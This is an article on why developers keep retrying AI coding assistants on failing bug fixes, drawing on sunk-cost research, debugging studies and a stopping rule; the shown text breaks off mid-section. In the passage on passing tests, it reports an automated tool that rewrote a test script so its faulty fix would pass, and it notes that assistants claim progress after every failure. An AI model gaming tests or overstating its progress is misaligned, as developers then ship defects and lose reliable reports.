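# Escalating commitment in debugging with AI, and its effect on code review

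## The debugging loop, persistence and oversight

Escalating commitment in debugging with AI occurs when a software developer keeps asking a coding assistant to fix a bug, despite repeated failures, because of the time and effort already spent. It remains unclear how common this is, and whether long runs of failed fixes make developers less careful when they check the code that finally seems to work. A coding assistant is any AI tool that suggests or writes code, from autocomplete to coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves over many steps. A debugging loop is a run of turns in which a developer asks the assistant for a fix, tests it, finds that it has failed and asks again.

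### An illustrative session

In this hypothetical session, a developer maintains a web shop whose customers lose their discount when they change the delivery address at checkout. Someone else wrote the checkout code. The developer's first message to the coding assistant gives the steps, the expected total and the actual total in sixty words. The first fix changes how the page redraws the address form. The developer reloads the page, enters a discount code and changes the address, and the discount disappears again. The second message adds that the browser shows no error. The second fix, which stores the discount code in the browser, also fails. The third message is "same result, discount gone", the fourth and fifth are both "still not working", and the sixth is "no". After the sixth fix, half an hour into the session, the discount stays.

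The developer must now approve a change of 140 lines in five files. Some are left over from the five failed attempts. Others introduce a bug that isn't visible on the screen. When the address changes, the server keeps the old discount instead of checking it again, so a code valid only for domestic deliveries would also reduce the price of a parcel going abroad.

Real logs contain similar sequences. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined a development manager's public prompt log, where nine consecutive messages concern one defect: a list selection disappeared when the user touched a neighbouring panel. Seven of the messages were brief negative reports, one described the failure precisely, and the last reported that the problem was solved. The precise description came three turns before the solution, and the message directly before the solution contained nothing new, so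 Sato does not credit the description with the success. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces part of a 91-turn conversation in which a student stuck on an assembly-language exercise writes "thats still wrong" and, much later, "doesnt work". These are single cases, so they don't show how often such runs occur. Negative reports like these are a form of pushback, meaning any message in which a developer corrects or rejects the AI's work or reports a failure in it.

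### How developers debug, and what the assistant takes over

Two 2026 studies of professionals found that debugging is less orderly in practice than in the textbook account, in which a developer forms a hypothesis about the cause of a fault, locates the faulty code, changes it and tests the result.

In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven developers at work and analysed recordings of five others who livestreamed their programming. The twelve developers worked on 17 debugging tasks over some 11 hours. Li and Coblenz divide debugging into four steps. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the fault, 57% building a mental model of its cause, 13% writing a fix and 18% validating it. They voiced loose guesses, which they refined or dropped as they read and ran the code, and none of them stated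 a formal hypothesis.

Failed fixes are not unusual in this setting. Tasks averaged 1.65 cycles of fixing and validating, and in nine of the 17 tasks the developer went back to the mental model after testing a first fix. One developer tried and failed to get an AI tool to fix a text-formatting problem, then fixed it by hand. However, Li and Coblenz excluded livestreams in which AI-generated debugging attempts dominated. The 1.65 average therefore describes debugging done mainly by people and is not a standard for judging how many AI attempts are too many.

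The second study, Starr and Storey's *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), concerns how debugging feels. It draws on interviews with 27 professional developers, most of them with more than a decade of experience. It describes how developers alternate between troubleshooting (working out why the system behaves as it does) and fixing, returning to troubleshooting whenever a fix fails. They keep a short mental list of "things to try". They count an attempt as progress if it yields a clue, even one that only rules out a possible cause, and they feel stuck when the list runs out. They grow more frustrated and tired the longer they spend on a problem, and mostly feel relief when it ends. Some interviewees reported a kind of blindness, in which they were certain that a piece of code did one thing when it did another.

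In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants built into code editors. Of these messages, 24.00% reported something broken and 3.76% signalled that an earlier fix had failed. The developers tended to describe symptoms or paste error messages and leave the assistant to work out the cause. They also asked it to explain existing code and, less often, to check its own results. In a debugging loop, then, the developer still notices the symptom, reports it and judges the outcome, but the assistant largely takes over the step that took 57% of the time in Li and Coblenz.

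Programmers hand over diagnosis to AI to varying degrees. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos programmers recorded of themselves working with AI, describes one who pasted browser errors into the chat with the words "Please fix it" and another who worked out a probable cause before telling the assistant exactly what to change. Handing over the diagnosis is not necessarily a mistake. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested current models on 610 programs and 3,022 altered versions of programs. The models located faults so accurately that encouraging them to use a debugger, a tool for stepping through running code, improved their results by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with letting them choose whether to use one.

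The developer may lose the basis for judging how the search is going. In the illustration, "still not working" shows only that one more fix was wrong, and a developer who has not read the fixes cannot know which causes the failure has ruled out. The developer may also never feel out of things to try, since the assistant can always produce another suggestion. This is an inference from the interviews, not one of their findings. Starr and Storey do argue that developers lack intuition about code they did not write, but for AI-written code they rely on two earlier studies of GitHub Copilot.

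### Persistence, over-persistence and past investment

Persistence, a neutral term here, means making another attempt after a failed one. Over-persistence means continuing, for whatever reason, past the point where another attempt is expected to use more resources than it saves. Where that point lies is a separate question.

The sunk-cost effect occurs when past investment that can't be recovered influences the decision to continue. Escalation of commitment is continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The two overlap, but a sunk cost can influence a decision without determining it, even in a project that is going well, whereas escalation requires both that the course of action is failing and that past investment keeps the person on it.

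The six attempts in the illustration, each about five minutes long, could fit any of these terms. If reading the unfamiliar checkout code would have taken two hours, six attempts may be plain persistence, and sensible. If a colleague at the next desk could have named the cause in five minutes, the later attempts were probably over-persistence, even if the developer continued only because they mistakenly believed the assistant was nearly there. If thinking of the twenty minutes already gone made the developer a little more willing to make the fifth attempt, that is a sunk-cost effect, and a harmless one if the attempt was worth making anyway. It is escalation of commitment if the developer had concluded that the assistant was guessing and would not have chosen to start using it then, but continued so that the twenty minutes would not be wasted. The log would contain the same six requests and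 the same approval in every case.

We can judge whether a developer persisted too long only if we know the alternatives and the chance that the next attempt would succeed. To show that past investment motivated the choice, we also need to know whether the developer would have made it with the same prospects but without having already spent twenty minutes. An experiment can test this by varying the past investment and holding the prospects constant. Session records, the logs or telemetry of what developers and coding assistants did during real work, normally don't allow that comparison.

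People can have ordinary reasons for repeating an attempt. A student in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) resubmitted the same task description because the generated code differed each time, and compared the results to work out what the AI had failed to grasp. Mistakes can also prolong a debugging loop. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of developers changing unfamiliar code, one participant followed a wrong plan from the AI and then spent half an hour on problems with the debugging set-up. For another participant, the AI identified the cause of a database error from the error message alone. *ChatGPT* notes that people can remain stuck when they and the AI share a flawed understanding of the program, which can lead to over-persistence without any sunk-cost effect.

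*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) uses the term "hallucination loop" for a fruitless cycle of trying a plausible fix, failing to verify it and trying again. This happened in several of its 24 screen recordings. The term describes the behavior without explaining why participants persisted. The recordings also show one participant making the opposite mistake, working through the AI's suggestions one by one but giving up in frustration before reaching the correct one. Counting only long loops would miss such cases.

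Coding agents do some of the repetition without the developer. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes tools that edited the same piece of code round after round, making nearly identical changes without fixing the defect. A record of ten failed edits may therefore include only one decision by the developer to continue.

### Oversight quality and its measures

Oversight quality is how reliably a developer detects and corrects faults in AI-written code before anyone uses it. In the illustration, it depends on whether the developer notices that foreign deliveries now receive a domestic discount. This is independent of whether six attempts were too many. A developer can persist for too long and still read the final change line by line, or can approve the first fix unread. Poor oversight may result from tiredness or from automation complacency, in which users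 check an automated system less because they assume it works. The fatigue and blindness reported by Starr and Storey are a reason to study review after long debugging loops, but their interviewees were recalling past experiences, and nobody measured how well they checked code.

In the measure closest to the definition, researchers seed the code with known faults and count how many the developer catches. The count is exact, but the situation is artificial and includes only the kinds of fault the researchers thought of.

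Reading time is easier to record but harder to interpret. One experienced programmer in *Vibe coding* accepted a large number of changes within two seconds because he recognised at once that they were what he wanted. A short reading time may mean that the developer is skilled or careless, and a long one may mean that they are careful or confused. Edits made before approval show that the developer has engaged with the code, but a lack of edits doesn't show neglect, because a correct change needs none.

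Shipped defects, the faults that reach users, are the outcome that matters most in practice, but they are slow to appear. According to *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay on fast.ai, people often realise only hours, weeks or even months later whether the code is any good. The number of shipped defects also depends on how many faults the assistant produced and on what tests and colleagues caught. It may rise because the code is worse, even if review has not changed.

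Passing tests cannot replace review. In one case from the study of automated issue solving, the tool's first fix failed the tests, and the tool then rewrote the test script to match its faulty code. A developer can also get working code without understanding it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that test results matched understanding for eight developers but not for two. One of those two passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution.

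Direct measures are laborious, so many analyses rely on two figures from session records. Acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that a developer accepts. Code survival is the share of AI-written code that remains in what the developer commits (saves to the project's history). Both depend on the quality of the code and on how carefully the developer checks it. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 20 are faulty. A developer who rejects exactly those 20 has an acceptance rate of 80%, but so does one who rejects 20 at random and accepts, on average, 16 of the faulty ones.

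Some developers accept AI-generated code without reading it. In vibe coding, the developer lets the AI write nearly all the code, often with little inspection. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in a post that said, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Diffs show what has changed in the code. Developers who do read the code also accept faulty code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 99.1% reported having accepted AI-generated code that later proved to contain a subtle bug. The figure does not measure how often this happened to each of them.

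Code survival has the same weakness. In *After months of coding with LLMs*, Willison relays the account of Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer who rebuilt a system with AI and only later reviewed the code properly. Fortin found two files with similar names doing much the same job. Both would have counted as surviving code until that review.

### Three questions in dispute

The length of a debugging loop doesn't show whether developers stop too late. That depends on how much effort the next attempt would take, how likely it is to succeed, and how much effort the alternatives would take.

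If developers do stop too late, it may be because they overrate the assistant or underestimate how quickly they would find the fault themselves, rather than because of the time they have already invested. This matters in practice because better information about the odds would help a developer who misjudges them, but might do little for one who keeps going because they have already spent half an hour.

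The last question is whether review suffers. Answering it requires comparing how well developers check a change after a long run of failures with how well they check a similar change that worked at the first attempt. The changes must be similar because code that took six attempts is likely to come from a harder problem and may contain more faults for that reason alone.

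## The view that developers become trapped by what they have invested

People who think developers stop too late can cite fifty years of experiments on escalation of commitment. The evidence is considerable, but more uneven than its reputation suggests. None of the classic experiments involved software, and the weakest part of the case is the inference from corporate budget decisions to debugging loops.

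### The classic experiments

Research on escalation began with a role-playing exercise that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. About 240 business students played the financial head of a company with falling earnings. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for development, while the other half read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. On average, students who had made the original choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Failure raised the allocation by almost $4 million among students who had made the original choice,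 but made little difference among those who had not.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave the same scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found that personal responsibility made no difference. Their participants put more money into the division that was doing better. However, the students Staw made responsible for the first choice also had to write a short justification of it, a step the replication left out because Białek and colleagues considered it a confound. But if escalation comes from defending a decision, writing the justification may have been part of the cause.

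FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure and one replication with mixed results under *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw. In an experiment with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. Responsibility probably matters under some conditions, but researchers don't yet know which.

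Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied how past spending affects decisions. In one scenario, the participant runs an airline company that has spent $10 million developing a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and far more economical. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) chose to spend the remaining 10% of the funds. Other participants read that the company had spent nothing on the project yet, that an employee was proposing to spend $1 million on it, and that the same rival plane was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed to the proposal.

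Participants who had already invested also thought the plane was more likely to succeed financially. They put its chance at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not invested. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or justified a decision to continue. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel later told half of their participants exactly how likely the project was to succeed, and these participants still showed the sunk-cost effect. If the same holds for debugging, telling a developer that the next fix has a one in ten chance of working might not be enough to make the developer stop.

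Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A university theatre sold season tickets to its first 60 buyers at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, buyers who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

This famous result is fragile. The price paid had no significant effect over the whole season, and the difference in the first half was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people respond to the size of the sum they have lost. The effect faded after six months, but that would not help a developer whose debugging loop lasts an hour.

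Past investment can also make people less willing to take a better alternative. Arkes and Blumer asked participants to imagine that they owned a printing company and that a bankrupt competitor was offering them a superior press for $10,000. Of those told they had just spent $200,000 on new delivery trucks, 77% would buy it. Of those told they had just spent that money on a new press, only 53% would, although the offer was just as large an improvement on what they had. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to a desire not to appear wasteful. For the same reason, a developer might hesitate to throw away five failed patches and return to the last working version.

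### Four explanations and what they predict

According to the self-justification account, people continue because stopping would mean admitting that an earlier decision was wrong. Staw's result fits this account, and Arkes and Blumer found some support for it. The share of people who would finish the project fell from 85% to 64% when the radar-plane scenario described somebody else's company.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's comparisons showed no such difference. Participants imagined holding tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one that had cost $100 and one that had cost $50, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 participants, 33 chose the more expensive trip. When other people imagined that they had won a choice between the same trips on the radio and had paid nothing, about half still chose the more expensive one. Arkes and Blumer called their evidence for the role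 of personal involvement equivocal, noting that personal commitment is hard to vary in a questionnaire. The ski-trip answers suggest that many participants were judging the trips by price rather than protecting money they had spent.

In a debugging loop, the developer chose to rely on the assistant and wrote the prompts, so they have their own choices to justify. But they can easily blame the assistant instead, because it wrote the fixes that failed.

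Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of lost time equals the square root of the minutes lost. Losing 25 minutes then hurts by 5 units, and losing 36 hurts by 6. A developer who has already lost 25 minutes risks only 1 more unit by spending another 11, while someone starting fresh would risk 3.3 units for the same 11 minutes. If the next fix works and the developer feels that the session was worthwhile after all, the whole loss disappears.

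Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to a certain loss. Stopping makes the loss of the 25 minutes certain, while another attempt might still get something for them. All this assumes that the developer still counts those minutes as a loss. Someone who comes back the next morning and regards them as gone should behave like someone new to the problem.

The completion effect is the tendency to keep going because the goal seems close. In Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane scenario, the company had spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, so either fact could explain a decision to continue. Conlon and Garland varied the two separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993). Willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was, and the amount already spent made little difference. Some of what Arkes and Blumer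 attributed to sunk costs may therefore be due to nearness to completion.

Developers can rarely measure how close they are to fixing a bug, so they have to infer it. A changed error message or a drop in the number of failing tests may be a clue. The assistant's claim that it has found the root cause is a much weaker clue, because it can make the same claim after every failed attempt.

*A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* attributes persistence to the pattern of losses and returns a person has experienced. Someone who has often seen success follow a run of failures learns to treat failure as a step toward success. A developer whose fourth or fifth retry has regularly worked would therefore keep retrying, even without pride or worry about waste. If the assistant had always succeeded on the first attempt, the developer should give up sooner,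 because a run of failures would be a clear break with the past. This kind of persistence is the hardest to distinguish from good judgment, since a history of late successes is evidence that the next attempt may work.

The table applies each explanation to pairs of developers who face the same bug.

| Explanation | Should persist longer | Should stop sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Persuaded the team to adopt the assistant | Took over the session from a colleague |
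| Loss framing | Still hopes to make the lost half hour pay off | Has written the half hour off |
| Nearness to completion | Has seen six failing tests become one | Has spent as long with no visible change |
| Occasional success | Has often had a late retry work | Has an assistant that succeeds at once or not at all |

Only self-justification and loss framing count as escalation of commitment, because they depend on what a developer has already invested in the debugging loop. The completion effect and a history of late successes could keep a developer going even after a single failure, when they would lose almost nothing by stopping.

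Responsibility, past investment, the apparent nearness of a solution and the memory of past successes may all keep a developer going in the same session, but a handover could help to separate them. Suppose one developer hands a debugging loop to another, who receives the full history and has the same skills and experience with the assistant. If the newcomer stops where the original developer would have carried on, responsibility or past investment likely explains the difference. If both would carry on, the apparent nearness of a solution or the memory of past successes may be enough to explain why.

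### Software projects that continued despite failing

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues pooled the results of more than 160 studies in *Cleaning up the big muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of what makes escalation more or less likely. People escalated more when they had already spent more time and money, were personally responsible for the decision, felt their ego was threatened or were closer to finishing. They also escalated more when they had more confidence or expertise, so senior developers can't assume that their experience protects them. People escalated less when they knew what else they could do with the resources, gathered more information, faced a riskier decision or expected to regret it.

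Several of these conditions are present in a debugging loop. The developer is unsure of the cause, and in the meta-analysis both uncertainty and information that performance is improving are associated with more escalation. An assistant that reports progress after each attempt supplies such information, whether or not it is true. Nothing in the chat shows how long it would take to read the code instead. But these are associations, and some of them would appear even among people who were deciding sensibly, because it is reasonable to be more willing to continue a project that is improving or nearly finished.

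The sunk-cost effect may be stronger in computing. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found a large effect overall, with a larger one in scenarios about information technology. Participants in these laboratory experiments decided whether to keep funding a project, so the results apply more to how people think about IT budgets than to how they debug.

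Mark Keil also studied real projects. His case study *Pulling the Plug* (1995) followed an IT project on which a company kept spending money without reaching its goal. He attributed the project's survival to project, psychological, social and organisational factors. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors, who reported that 30% to 40% of projects escalated to some degree and that those projects turned out worse. Of the explanations the researchers compared, the completion effect best distinguished projects that escalated from those that didn't.

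That finding gives some reason to suspect that developers persist more because a fix nearly works than because of the hours they have already lost. However, the auditors were judging projects in hindsight, and it is easier to say that a project should have been stopped when it ended badly.

Desai and Chulkov, in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, likewise describe escalation as common in management information systems, the software organisations run on. They set out two models, one in which continuing a project is irrational and one in which it is rational. Large projects have sponsors, and managers whose careers may suffer if they cancel. A developer fixing a broken checkout page usually has neither, so the organisational part of Keil's explanation largely does not apply.

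### How practitioners describe the trap

Some programmers who work with AI warn of a "sunk cost" anti-pattern (a common response to a problem that tends to make it worse). The developer continues a session that is going badly because they have already spent time on it, when starting a new one would be quicker.

In *Building software by rolling the dice* (2026), a qualitative study of vibe coding, practitioners often describe debugging with AI as a throw of the dice, where they prompt again and hope for a better result. The fast.ai essay *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* makes a similar comparison to slot machines.

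The two descriptions imply different motives. A developer caught by sunk costs continues because of the hour already lost, while one rolling dice continues because the next attempt might work, and may not care how many came before. The dice description is a better fit when attempts occasionally succeed. A developer could have both motives.

All of this evidence is testimony, which shows that some developers recognise the experience and that the idea of a trap did not come only from psychologists. It doesn't show how often developers get trapped, and people who write about long debugging loops are likely to remember the ones that ended badly. They may also be wrong about their own motives. Someone who looks back on three wasted hours can easily blame sunk cost, even if they kept going because they sincerely believed the next fix would work.

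Knowing about sunk costs may not protect people much either. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had studied sunk costs in lectures and their textbook that semester. About a third of them chose the more expensive trip, the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

### From corporate budgets to a five-minute retry

On the face of it, developers debugging with AI are unlikely to become trapped by what they have invested. Staw's students made a single decision about $20 million after five years of results, whereas a developer decides every few minutes whether to type another message, usually with nobody watching. The sums are small, the feedback is quick, and the developer can stop at any point without asking permission.

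The lack of an audience may matter less than it seems, since Sleesman and colleagues found that public evaluation of a decision had little to do with escalation. A more serious difference is that developers sink mostly time and effort into a debugging loop, rather than money.

In 2001 the marketing researcher Dilip Soman argued that people are less sensitive to sunk time than to sunk money because time can't be stored or replaced, is harder to add up, and is something people have less practice tracking. When participants in one of Soman's scenarios chose which of two projects to work on, money already spent influenced their choice, but time already spent had practically no effect. If Soman was right, a lost half hour should have little influence on what a developer does next.

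In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 American adults. They measured each effect on a scale where 0 means that past investment made no difference to the choice. In the project scenario, Soman had found effects of 0.32 for money and 0.02 for time. The replication found 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time, so sunk time had a clear effect. In a scenario about theatre and concert tickets, people again responded differently to time and money, but the gap was smaller than in Soman's study.

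Soman also reported that teaching people to think of time as they think of money made the sunk-time effect appear. Petrov and colleagues found no sign of this, but they used a short reading passage, whereas Soman used a class.

The replication removes a good reason to dismiss the idea that developers fall into this trap when debugging, but it doesn't show that they do. The participants only imagined losing time, and real behaviour can differ. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect in a task where they made the choices for real. Petrov and colleagues mention an experiment in which sunk time mattered only above a certain amount. If debugging works the same way, developers would show the effect only in long retry loops, not by the second or third retry.

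Effort that people have actually spent has some influence on their choices. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. The lottery they had earned was kept by 23% of participants, while the other 77% switched. The tendency to overvalue one's possessions accounted for about a third of the effect.

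A debugging loop is what psychologists call a progress decision, where a person must put in more effort to get any result at all. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) argue that sunk effort may matter more in these decisions, and that earlier studies found little effect because they looked at choices between options that were already available.

Their experiments are the closest in scale to a retry. The 36 laboratory and 89 online participants saw a series of small "projects", each with a stated chance of between 40% and 60% of earning a dollar. To pursue a project, they had to solve an arithmetic problem within seconds. Some projects then required another problem, which participants could solve or abandon the project. Their answers had no effect on whether the project succeeded. According to the fitted model, a typical laboratory participant took on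 about 75% of new projects but continued about 93% of those for which they had already solved a problem. Online, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

Past effort may not explain all of that gap, because continuing was also the easier option. Someone continuing had only one problem left, whereas someone starting a new project knew that it might require a second. A better comparison is between projects that had begun with an easier problem and those that had begun with a harder one. In both experiments, participants were more willing to face a hard second problem if the first had also been hard. This comparison still leaves some doubt, because only people who had accepted a hard first problem reached the second decision, and they may have minded hard problems less. Bogdanov and colleagues add that they could not fully separate the effort people had spent from the time it had taken.

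The strongest reply to the objection about scale is that small choices add up. Suppose a developer gets into eight debugging loops a week and makes three attempts too many in each, at five minutes an attempt. That wastes two hours a week, although no single retry seemed long enough to think about. The stakes in Staw's scenario forced the students to stop and consider the decision, whereas a developer can type another "still not working" in two seconds. Białek and colleagues cite penny auctions as a real case of the sunk-cost effect. Every bidder has to pay their last bid, but only the highest bidder gets the product, so each small raise can seem worth making to avoid losing the previous ones.

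In a debugging loop, a failed fix can rule out a cause, provided that somebody reads it, whereas a bidder in such an auction learns little from being outbid. The developer also makes decisions often, and each one is a chance to stop, with new evidence about how well the assistant is doing. The three surplus attempts in the example are an assumption, and escalation experiments can't provide the real number.

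## The view that another attempt is often the right choice

Calling an attempt surplus implies that the developer could have known beforehand that it wasn't worth making. Several researchers doubt that people usually can, and some economists argue that it is often sensible to take past costs into account. A retry also takes little effort, while the alternative may be an hour of reading somebody else's code. The strength of this defence depends on how fast the chance of success falls with each attempt, and on what failed attempts do to the code. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in tests without a developer present.

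### Ambiguous failure

In 1987 the management researcher Michael Bowen questioned whether the escalation experiments had ever presented people with a truly failed course of action. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues set out the reasoning in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*. Bad news shows that a course is failing only if the decision maker already has a credible standard to compare it with. Without one, the same news could fit a project that is beyond rescue or one that needs more time, so continuing is not demonstrably an error. They add that the escalation literature never explained how a situation could be both failing and uncertain.

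Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, tested the idea on 208 students in an investment task. Students who saw the situation as unclear reinvested more than those who saw it as clearly bad, who stopped investing. Students who had a standard also reinvested less when results fell below it. *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* describes a similar experiment, in which participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending, and they increased it less if they had a standard.

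Radzicki and colleagues applied the argument to Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that Staw had used as a model case of escalation. The fair's projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss passed $300 million. But the provincial premier, William Bennett, told them that the fair was also meant to attract tourists, trade and international attention and to leave useful infrastructure behind. If the fair is judged by those goals, an operating loss does not prove that it failed. However, almost any project can pass such a test if its sponsor may add goals later, and a politician under attack has a strong incentive to cite such goals.

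In a debugging loop, the developer can usually see that a fix has failed, because the discount is still missing, but not whether the whole approach is failing. One failed fix is little evidence either way, because the assistant may have found the right function and made a small mistake in it, or may be guessing. Bowen's argument is therefore a fair defence of the second or third retry. It is weaker for the tenth, and a developer can set a standard in advance far more easily than the planners of a world's fair can. A developer who had no standard didn't ignore one, but that doesn't make another retry worthwhile.

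### Reasons to take past costs into account

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people in many situations have good reason to consider sunk costs, because past costs carry information, affect reputations or use up limited money and time. This differs from textbook economics, which treats sunk costs as irrelevant to a rational decision.

Each of the three has a counterpart in debugging. Failed attempts can provide information by ruling out some causes and showing how well the assistant handles this code. Reputation matters if a developer has promised colleagues to make the new tool work and dropping it at the first setback would make it harder to get their support next time.

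Continuing to retry under a deadline can be rational even when it looks irrational. Suppose a release is 100 minutes away and fixing the bug by hand would take 60. After 50 minutes of failed retries, the developer no longer has time to fix it by hand, so another retry is the only way to make the release, however poor its chances. The developer had a reason to stop retrying after 40 minutes, when there was just enough time left for the manual fix, so a sensible last retry can result from the earlier mistake of not stopping.

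Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, suggest that sunk costs can make up for a poor memory. Someone who has forgotten some of the reasons for starting a project can infer from a large past investment that the reasons were good. In their experiment, participants with no memory constraint were less willing to continue when sunk costs were high, and the tendency reversed when the experimenters limited what they could remember. A developer returning to a chat after lunch may be in a similar position, because the log preserves every failed fix but probably not the developer's reasons for thinking the last one was close. Rereading the code would be a better way to decide whether to try again than counting the messages.

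In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that many supposed sunk-cost fallacies in people and animals are not fallacies, and that reluctance to give up may help individuals learn. He thinks the convincing examples mostly come from organisations, where causes such as competition are a likelier explanation than psychology. He defines the fallacy as ignoring the option with the highest marginal return in favour of one chosen many times before. By that definition, too, a long debugging loop is not in itself proof of a fallacy.

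*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reports an experiment in which the sunk-cost effect reversed when people made the choices for real. This supports Gwern's doubts about the effect in individuals and suggests that some people give up too early.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) separates the effect of past costs from that of future prospects in organisations' decisions, using mergers in which the buyer commits to paying a fixed number of its own shares. Market swings before completion then change the final price by chance. An increase in cost from the lower to the upper quartile of these changes made firms 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later. Competition is a poor explanation for an effect of chance price movements, so this result counts against the second half of Gwern's claim. But executives who overpaid may still be protecting their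 reputations, which McAfee and colleagues would not call irrational.

### A stopping rule

The dispute over motives leaves open how many attempts are worth making. A simple rule gives an answer. Suppose that another attempt takes c minutes of the developer's time and fixes the bug with probability p, and that fixing the bug by hand takes M minutes. A developer who stops now needs M minutes. One who makes a single further attempt, and turns to manual repair if it fails, needs on average

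c + (1 − p) × M

minutes. This is less than M when c is less than p × M, so another attempt is worth making when

p > c/M.

The time already spent does not appear in the calculation, so a developer who has lost half an hour should make the same choice as a colleague who has just sat down with the same knowledge of the bug. Past failures matter only because they change p, or sometimes M.

The rule assumes that M stays fixed and that p falls with each failure. If so, once an attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either, so the developer only needs to consider the next attempt. The numbers in the table are invented. The chance of success starts at 50% and halves after each failure, and manual repair takes 60 minutes. The last two columns show the average minutes each attempt saves or loses, first if it takes 4 minutes and then if the developer also spends 6 minutes reviewing the change.

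| Attempt | Chance of success | Net minutes at 4 per attempt | Net minutes at 10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | +26 | +20 |
| Second | 25% | +11 | +5 |
| Third | 12.5% | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| Fourth | 6.25% | −0.25 | −6.25 |

If an attempt takes 4 minutes, it is worth making only if its chance of success is at least 4/60, or 6.7%, so the developer should stop after three failures. If it takes 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 16.7%, and the developer should stop after two. A developer who leaves out review time will underestimate how long each attempt takes and make one attempt too many.

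The second threshold applies to a developer who reviews every change, including failed ones. A developer who waits until the bug is gone to review the change spends the 6 minutes only on a success, which then saves 54 minutes instead of 60. The threshold becomes 4/54, or 7.4%, and stopping after three failures is still right. This seems to favor leaving failed fixes unread, but only if they leave nothing behind in the code and the developer would learn nothing from them.

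Stopping slightly too early or too late makes little difference. In the 4-minute case, the fourth attempt wastes 15 seconds on average, the fifth about two minutes, and later ones nearly the full four. Most of the wasted time therefore comes from runs that go far past the threshold.

M is the time the best alternative takes. In the web-shop session, where attempts took five minutes, a developer whose alternative was two hours with the checkout code should try again at any chance above about 4%. If a colleague could solve the problem in ten minutes, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Similarly, c counts only the developer's own time. If a coding agent works for twenty minutes while the developer does something else, c may be only the two minutes needed to write the request and test the result.

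### Why the chance falls

A run of failures can lower p even if the assistant works just as well on the tenth attempt as on the first. In another invented example, the assistant faces 100 bugs. It has a 60% chance per attempt of fixing each of 60 bugs, and it can never fix the other 40. The first attempt fixes 36 of the 100. The second fixes 22.5% of those that are left, the third about 12% and the fourth about 5%. The rate falls because each attempt removes only fixable bugs, so a bug that remains after three attempts is probably one of the 40.

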